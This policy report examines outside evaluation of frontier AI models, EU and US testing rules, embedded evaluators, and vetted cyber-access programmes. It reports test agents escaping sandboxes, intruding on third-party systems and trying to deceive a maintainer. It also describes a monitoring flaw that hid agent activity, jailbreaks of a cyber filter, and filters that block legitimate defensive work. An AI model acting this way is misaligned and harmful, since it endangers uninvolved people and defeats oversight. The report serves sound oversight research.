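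Evaluators usually query the model remotely through its API, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Some receive an unreleased version, or one without the usual refusals. Some have had no time with the model before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days.

A company's safe harbour, by contrast, protects people the company doesn't know, but gives them no more access than other customers have. An evaluator gets a special version of the model and often a contact at the company, but must accept terms on confidentiality and security. The developer must also be willing to have the model tested. Anthropic's safety policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication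 of any assessment that uses non-public information.

The developers seem to benefit from outside evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI and the British institute have "materially improved the security of our systems". But this is a willing company's account of its own partners, so it is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would treat an evaluator.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU has tried to replace some of this discretion with rules. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so, but companies may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since 2 August 2026.

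The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, qualified independent evaluators must test it for systemic risks. The Code specifies four such risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large groups or powerful people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, be able to handle information securely, and agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

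A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, if a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, outsiders don't have to test the new version as long as it scores no higher on tests of general ability and of the dangerous skill, and nothing else suggests more risk. The reference model can be one that was already on sale when the Code appeared, and outsiders may never have tested it in this way.

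The other excuse is failing to find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Small companies are not excused, though they can ask for help from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. It sets no fixed period, but gives at least 20 working days as suitable for most risks and methods. The depth of access depends on the test and can include the model's internal signals, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also provide relevant information, such as the hidden instructions it gives the model, and enough computing power to repeat a test.

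A company in a hurry could argue that ten days were enough for its method. It would have to defend that claim to the AI Office, because its report on each model must either describe the access that evaluators received and include any available reports from them, or explain why no evaluators took part.

After a model's release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications, as Longpre and colleagues asked companies to do in 2024.

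The Code's promise not to retaliate is broader than HackerOne's text, because it rules out both "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. A signatory may neither sue an evaluator nor close the evaluator's account. The evaluator must meet five conditions:

- not intentionally disrupting the model's availability, unless the company has allowed it
- not intentionally accessing or misusing users' confidential data in breach of EU law, and deleting any such data
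- not intentionally using the access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- not using the findings to threaten anyone
- following the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws

The company's procedure may not delay publication of findings for more than 30 working days after the company learns of them, unless there is an exceptional reason, such as a finding that would itself increase the risk. Because of the word "intentionally", an evaluator whose agent does something nobody asked of it should keep the protection.

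The promise appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted, not those who test without applying. A bias tester would also struggle to be accepted. The Code lists discrimination among the harms signatories should consider when identifying risks, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the test by Gao and colleagues, only the oldest model favoured White-coded names. A company could therefore reasonably argue that hiring bias is not a systemic risk and that the Code gives a bias tester no access.

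### The American 30-day window

The United States has set up a voluntary scheme run largely by security agencies. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to make a licence or approval compulsory.

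An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American maximum is about as long as the minimum that the Code suggests for most tests. Fourteen days would have been about half that. The government may have more time before the public gets the model, because the period ends when trusted partners get it.

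| | EU Code, before release | EU Code, after release | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Evaluators appointed by the developer | Applicants who meet the developer's criteria | The federal government |
| For what? | Systemic risks | Systemic risks | Cyber capabilities |
| How long? | At least 20 working days suits most tests | No period set | Up to 30 calendar days |
| Who learns the results? | The AI Office, through the developer's report | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes | Nobody outside has a right to them |

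CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reported that the government had finished the framework by early August but had not published it by mid-September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

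The government has some reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which skills worry it most. It could still publish a list of the models tested and the length of each test without creating either problem, which would let outsiders see whether developers were using the scheme.

### When test agents acted on real systems

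Evaluators test an AI agent's cyber skills by giving it a simulated network to attack. They often remove the developer's filters first. In July 2026, agents in such tests reached computers belonging to people not involved in the tests.

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models | The British institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the test ran | Inside OpenAI | In an outside evaluator's environment | At the institute |
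| Why the agents could reach the internet | They got out of a closed test environment | Someone had configured the environment wrongly | The institute had allowed it |
| What the agents did | Broke into live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations | Took 19 unsanctioned actions |

Only the OpenAI case involved an escape. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, after a review with Irregular. Anthropic said the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

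The British institute gave the fullest account of its own test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

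These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. The institute also could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It investigated and found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert member of the public prevented it.

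The June executive order directed the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, and made no exception for testers. An American evaluator in this situation would have to rely on the rule that only intentional access is a crime, and on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

### The pause and the new conditions

Anthropic responded by pausing external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for what Reuters reported as "several weeks". By 31 August it had resumed them. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices:

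- Run tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Confirm beforehand that the model cannot get out and that the task has a permitted solution.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model exceeds its limits.

Customers who use models with the ordinary safeguards do not have to follow these practices. The British institute has also tightened its own tests. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring.

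The restrictions mainly protect outsiders. The three organisations and the software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive had not agreed to be part of a test and could not have limited the damage in advance. Anthropic had previously relied only on the set-up of the test environment to protect them, so one mistake was enough to put them at risk.

The effect on testing is harder to measure. For several weeks, outsiders could not run cyber evaluations of Anthropic's models before release, when a finding can most easily lead to changes. The company did not publish how many tests it delayed. A more lasting effect is that tests are less realistic. The British institute had allowed agents to use the internet because a capable attacker would have it. Without internet access, an agent may fail a test because it cannot download a common tool, yet succeed for an attacker, so the test will understate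 the danger. Anthropic will still consider internet access for some tests if it and the evaluator can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

Stating the limits in the prompt also changes what a test measures. The British institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because with earlier models this had not seemed necessary. A test with the instruction shows whether a model obeys a stated rule, but no longer shows what the model does when nobody has thought to state one. The institute discovered the problem because its test lacked the instruction. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added a test that cannot be completed within the rules, to see whether a model will break them to finish.

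Evaluators may also lose some independence. The EU's Code bars a company from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without their express permission, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them. But if Anthropic helps to detect and stop runs that go out of bounds, it will probably need to see those runs. An evaluator that wants internet access may therefore have to give up some confidentiality.

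Most of the new practices still seem worthwhile. Checking that a task is solvable and that the environment is closed takes some staff time but makes the results more reliable. Only the ban on internet access could hide a danger, and Anthropic allows exceptions to it. Small evaluators will find the requirements hardest to meet, because live monitoring and repeated escape tests take people and computing power.

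### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers learn little about how a developer uses its model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, and has access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee who assesses the same risks. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed his company to embedded evaluation.

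In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider sending queries to Claude could not have found it.

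On a second visit, after the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They could ask staff how the company had compiled its data and request a fuller set of records, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

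Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer for the developer and more informative, since remote access means sending credentials over the internet, where someone could steal them. On site, the company can provide the computers, log what evaluators do and check what they take away. But evaluators will overhear things outside their assignment and could later join a competitor. The paper suggests cooling-off periods before such moves, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners.

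Developers may be more worried about what evaluators will write, because a written finding can end up in court. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's report on an AI company could be demanded too. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a narrow right for the company to remove sensitive details, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. If the company refuses a request for information, it should explain why.

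They mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. This option would undermine these recommendations, because a company could invite evaluators in, take credit for doing so and leave if the findings were embarrassing. Any contract with such a clause should at least require the evaluator to disclose when the company uses it.

### Audits and conditional safe harbours

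Brundage and colleagues had proposed broader audits in January 2026. They want auditors to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards, much as accountants check financial statements. The audits would cover the whole company instead of one model, including misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

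One proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much they rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice and is the recommended minimum for developers of advanced models. At the second, which under the proposal leading companies should reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. No existing evaluation offers that assurance, so readers of a favourable report still have to trust the company to some extent.

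The proposal's targeted safe harbours would protect only auditors who follow established best practice. The summer's incidents show that this condition could be hard to apply. In July, according to the British institute, tests of advanced models commonly used open internet access and disabled filters. By the end of August, Anthropic's default was no internet access. An evaluator that ran a test with open internet access in July and was sued in October would need the court to judge it by July's standards.

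Anthropic wrote its new conditions itself, and if they became the legal standard for best practice, a developer would be setting the terms on which its critics had protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body would be a better source of the standard, but it would have to update its rules quickly, since common practice changed within weeks.

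Illinois has taken up part of the idea in SB 315, which, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit checks a company against its legal duties, so it may not look for problems the law doesn't cover.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. This arrangement is meant to continue, unlike the three-week visit in March. Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Both companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work, and for a committee of the board to receive the reports. It is voluntary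 and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

These are promises about future access. Charnock and colleagues, writing after the two chief executives made them, still recommend that developers "begin hosting embedded assessments now". More concretely, Anthropic has resumed external cyber tests, changed its own testing and said it plans an independent review of the incidents by METR. OpenAI allowed the six-day investigation and submitted Astra to the government. The value of the new commitments will depend on terms that neither company had publicly settled when it made them, above all who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish unfavourable findings and whether the company can end the arrangement.

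### Whether deep access for a few can replace shallow access for many

A developer that has let evaluators into its offices has a fairly strong argument against also letting uninvited outsiders test its products for dangerous capabilities. One evaluator with an unfiltered version of a model learns more than many customers whose requests the model refuses, and no customer could have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Limiting this deeper access to a few people also reduces the chance that an unfiltered model or a working attack will leak.

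The argument fails for bias, mainly because the selected evaluators look for other problems. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to begin with the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and the alignment of models. The American framework concerns cyber abilities. Nobody in either arrangement has the job of running the CV test, which needs no special access. Evaluators at OpenAI also would not see how an employer had configured a hiring chatbot built on OpenAI's model. They would have no access to Midjourney or a small vendor of CV-screening software unless those companies made their own agreements.

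There are also too few evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified to do embedded work, and that such work may take staff away from testing before release. METR carried out the pilot at Anthropic and helped investigate OpenAI, and both Anthropic and the British institute intend to have it review their incidents. METR may be the best choice each time, but the few organisations on which so much depends are likely to share the same blind spots. Several had considered open internet access an acceptable risk until July.

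Deep access would be more useful for studying bias if the evaluators who have it investigated questions from people who don't. A researcher with an ordinary account could report that a model seemed to favour some names, and an embedded evaluator could then examine the probability of each answer and look for the cause in the training data. The researcher would still need an account that stayed open and enough queries to detect the difference. The EU's Code treats the two kinds of testing as complementary. It lists bug bounties, community-run evaluations and work with independent researchers as examples of ways to monitor a model after release, but it requires signatories to give access only to the evaluators they select.

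## Restricted access to models with cyber capabilities

In 2026 the leading developers kept cyber safeguards on for ordinary customers and relaxed them for people and organisations they had approved. These programmes let approved users test other software with the model. A bank's security staff, for example, might use it to find flaws in the bank's own software before an attacker does. The programmes give almost no permission to test the model itself, as outside evaluators do to find out what it can do, and they do not help a researcher who wants to test it for bias.

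### Why developers check the person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published when the programme launched in February, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why legitimate and harmful use are hard to tell apart. The owner of a program might type this before fixing the flaws, but someone who has stolen the code might type the same words to plan a break-in. Both need the same answer, and a filter that reads only the request cannot distinguish them, so the developer must either turn away the owner or help the thief.

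A developer that knows who is asking can answer a request from one user and refuse the same request from another. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the model's response changes with the user's level of access. OpenAI asked for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a publicly known vulnerability. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With the safeguards for approved users, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also built the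 exploit and tried it on a test service.

The developers also monitor approved users and require stronger logins, because an identity check cannot show what somebody will do and an attacker could steal an approved account.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen cyber requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

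The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered requests about advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, where its training still made it refuse nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, answered 95.0%. OpenAI ran this test itself and counted answers without judging their quality. Blue users can get help with reviewing code or analysing malware, but hardly any with attacks.

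Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI excludes people under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned work.

Approved users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The terms for organisations, as they stood in August, let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the customer's liability is uncapped. Unlike a safe harbour, these terms require the tester to protect the company.

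In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and argued against trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It has published its account requirements in detail, but according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it also weighs the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants cannot check that judgement against a published standard.

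A rejected applicant may get another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. There is no appeal, even for people who have done nothing wrong. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and told the owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

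Organisations can also benefit without joining. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf, keeping control of the models and giving customers the findings.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies because the model could find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This scheme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic published no tiers or tests for applicants. It said a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

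Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic reduced the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged the two schemes into three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model. The table gives the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
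| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity check, description of the work, basic account security | Proof of the team's work, background checks, controlled devices and networks | Similar controls, and an explanation of what the Red Team tier blocks |
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to incidents | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems |
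| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None, because each review involves the US government |

A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work. Every administrator of an organisation's account counts towards its user cap. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit.

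Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review conversations that automated checks have flagged. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they qualified for. In October, Anthropic also listed general grounds for refusal in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. They include non-defensive work, an identity Anthropic cannot confirm, a legal environment in which somebody could compel an organisation to hand over access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. This is more than OpenAI publishes, but applicants still cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

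Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards on ten simulated multi-step attacks, with five attempts at each. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. That is 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. For attacks like these, Anthropic therefore depends on vetting and monitoring at the Red Team tier, though it still blocks some acts there, such as deploying ransomware.

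### Google's Fairwind

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in early September only to "trusted defenders" in its Fairwind Program, together with CodeMender, a tool for fixing flaws. *Policy Pulse* reports that Google was working with more than 650 partners, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but had not published its eligibility criteria. Independent researchers therefore could not tell in September what evidence to prepare, and rejected applicants had no published rule to cite in contesting the decision. *Policy Pulse* made the same complaint about OpenAI, but that seems too strong, because OpenAI had already published some of its requirements.

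### Testing with the model and testing the model

| Programme | Using the model to test other software | Testing the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Allowed on systems the user owns or has permission to test | Not included, though OpenAI runs some private bounties that researchers apply to join |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Allowed on the member's own systems and in bug bounties, with separate approval for client work | Not included, though Anthropic takes jailbreak reports separately |
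| Google's Fairwind | Allowed for approved defenders | No permission reported |

A Daybreak member who tries to jailbreak GPT-6 is testing OpenAI's own system, so they would need OpenAI's permission as well as approval for the programme. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full at every tier. In June Anthropic planned to add "safety testers" to Glasswing, which might have brought safety testing and security work together, but it built the October tiers around security work.

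Researchers can also test Anthropic's safeguards through a programme it has opened on HackerOne, where they can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, a model on general sale. The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's older jailbreak bounty cover the test questions, details of the safeguards and the identity of other testers, but Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

Cyber approval also doesn't lift restrictions outside cybersecurity. If a chatbot normally refuses a question about ethnicity, a researcher testing it for bias in CV screening would get the same refusal with Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access as with an ordinary account.

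### The June directive on foreign nationals

Fable 5 came from the same base as Mythos 5, but Anthropic trained it to refuse offensive work and put a filter in front of it. On 12 June, days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order was an export-control directive and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which explains why the order covered those employees.

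Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from all customers, including Americans. It probably could not quickly check the nationality of everyone using a business account.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security start-up, traced the directive to tests by Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models. Amazon had found ways past Fable's filter. By Stamos's account, it got the model to find individual flaws and write small demonstrations of them, but not to search a large program for hours and then build a complete attack, which is Mythos's particular strength. Stamos, an outsider, offered two guesses about the government's reasons for reacting as it did. Officials might have been worried about cyberattacks and misunderstood the finding, or they might have wanted an excuse to punish a company out of political favour.

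Stamos organised an open letter in which cybersecurity leaders urged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to reverse the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were quite good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Stamos said other models on general sale, including some Chinese ones, could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do. If so, the order deprived defenders of a tool while doing little to hinder attackers. This argument is stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, so restricting it would hinder attackers more.

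On 27 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to *Policy Pulse*. The day before, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to restrict the release. Both restrictions on general sale later ended. By August OpenAI was offering Sol with ordinary safeguards, and in October Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 among the models that anyone could use. It is unclear whether the open letter influenced the outcome.

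Nationality is a poor criterion for controlling this danger, though it is easy to write into an order. An American criminal could have used the bypass that Amazon found, while the order shut out a foreign engineer on Anthropic's safety staff. The best argument for using nationality is that hostile states employ many of the most capable attackers. Checking an organisation's work, ownership and legal position addresses that concern more directly, and Anthropic now does this for applicants to its highest tier. Britain reportedly plans to protect only accredited British nationals doing security research, which combines both approaches.

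### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as "conservative" and says they block most cyber work, although customers can use these models to review their own code.

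Approval seems to come quickly for some people. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* describes a wait of a few days after Anthropic's model refused a request. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. The newsletter defended the block and suggested that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or credit for finding a flaw. Both accounts involve people who were approved, so they provide little evidence of how long others wait or how many fail.

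Both companies warn that approved members can still run into blocks. Anthropic's test of its tiers does not measure this problem, because it used simulated attacks that Defense Access is supposed to stop. Defenders would learn more from the share of permitted tasks, such as confirming a flaw in their own software, that each tier wrongly blocks.

### Who is left out

*Policy Pulse* argued in September that private vetting lists structurally exclude independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software that companies depend on. Anthropic has since opened its Defense tier to both groups. In October it asked individuals for a record of reported flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. By December the tier's listed requirements were an identity check, a description of the work, account security and acceptance of the terms.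 This change should make it easier for newcomers to qualify.

Individuals still cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier. A freelancer with a client's written permission to attack its network gets fewer capabilities than an employee of a testing firm doing the same job. One practical reason is that a freelancer cannot easily offer the background checks and controlled networks that Anthropic requires of a company. But Anthropic could let freelancers meet equivalent conditions, for example by working on a computer that an accredited firm controls.

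Restricted access also gives AI developers power over a market in which many of the applicants compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A testing firm that waits two months for approval while a rival already has it could lose clients, however good its staff are. The option to appeal to someone outside the developer would matter most in such cases.

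Both companies have offered help to people who lack money or staff. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a Daybreak initiative that gives priority to defenders such as local governments, nonprofits and open-source projects, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source projects that ask for them. Maintainers can get a list of flaws from these scans without being vetted, but they cannot direct the model's search.

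### How much misuse vetting can prevent

The argument for vetting is that an unrestricted model, which can complete two-thirds of the attacks in Anthropic's test, would help a criminal who could not carry them out alone. Vetting requires users to give their real identity, so the developer can connect any suspicious request to a name. Access with weaker safeguards also requires stricter checks. Someone who lied to get Anthropic's Defense Access would still face the safeguards that blocked 46 of the 50 simulated attacks.

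OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users it has caught misusing a model, so outsiders cannot judge how well the checks work. Vetting also does not stop an honest user's agent from going beyond its instructions, as agents did in the British institute's tests. OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run security work in isolated environments and to monitor what agents do.

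Restricting one company's model helps only as long as attackers cannot get a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI predicted in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including some that anyone can download, and presented trusted access as a way to reach defenders first. On that reasoning, the value of these programmes depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get similar models.

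### What the defenders found

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Companies and Anthropic have rated more than 33,000 of these critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data. The figures come from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently.

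Developers had released just over 9,300 patches by October, equal to about 7% of the flaws counted, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws has become much easier than checking and fixing them, so giving more people access to look for flaws will not by itself make software safer.

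The quality of the reports is in dispute. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, found that only one of the five flaws Mythos reported in it was valid. According to a summary on Particle News, independent reviewers checked a sample of Mythos findings and judged more than 90% valid. Five reports on one project are too few to establish a general error rate, and the summary does not explain how the reviewers chose their sample. Partners who check flaws in their own code may weed out mistakes that a volunteer would have to investigate from scratch.

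Sharing findings can reduce that burden. Babu reported for Reuters that Anthropic has told Glasswing partners they may share findings with other companies, open-source maintainers, regulators or the public if they follow responsible-disclosure rules. *Policy Pulse* recommends that organisations require a working demonstration or a patch with each AI-produced report they receive. This rule would spare maintainers many false alarms. But a researcher without approval may be unable to meet it with the same model, because the model can refuse to write the demonstration for an ordinary account.

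## Fixed limits compared with case-by-case decisions

Anthropic lets an organisation in its Red Team tier approve up to 75 users, but uses judgement to decide which organisations may join. Most exemptions and access schemes combine fixed limits with judgement. Many also use fixed categories, such as a nationality or a list of permitted acts, which an official can apply much like a number, without using judgement.

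The table compares the eight cases on the six questions that determine an exemption's scope, with the American and British computer-crime rules on separate lines. N marks a number, C a fixed category and J a judgement about the particular case.

| Case | Who? | Which systems? | Which purposes? | Which acts? | How much? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption for security research | Anyone | Lawfully acquired, or with the owner's permission (C) | Good-faith security research (J) | Getting past digital locks (C) | No limit | Avoid harm (J); renewal every three years (N) |
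| US policy on computer-crime charges | Anyone | Any | Good-faith security research (J) | Unauthorised access (C) | No limit | Avoid harm (J) |
| Reported British defence | Accredited British nationals (C) | Internet-facing (C) | Finding vulnerabilities (C) | Scanning (C) | Stop at the first flaw (C) | Test in person (C) |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone | Those the company lists (C) | Good-faith AI research (J) | Testing, including bypassing safeguards (C) | The company's ordinary rate limits (N) | Report to the company (C); avoid harm (J) |
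| EU rule on sensitive data | Providers and deployers of AI (C) | Any AI system or model | Correcting bias likely to cause listed harms (J) | Processing sensitive data (C) | What is strictly necessary (J) | Delete the data after correcting the bias (J) |
| British testing for child abuse images | Whomever a minister authorises (J) | Any technology | Finding out whether it can make illegal images (C) | Acts that would be listed offences (C) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
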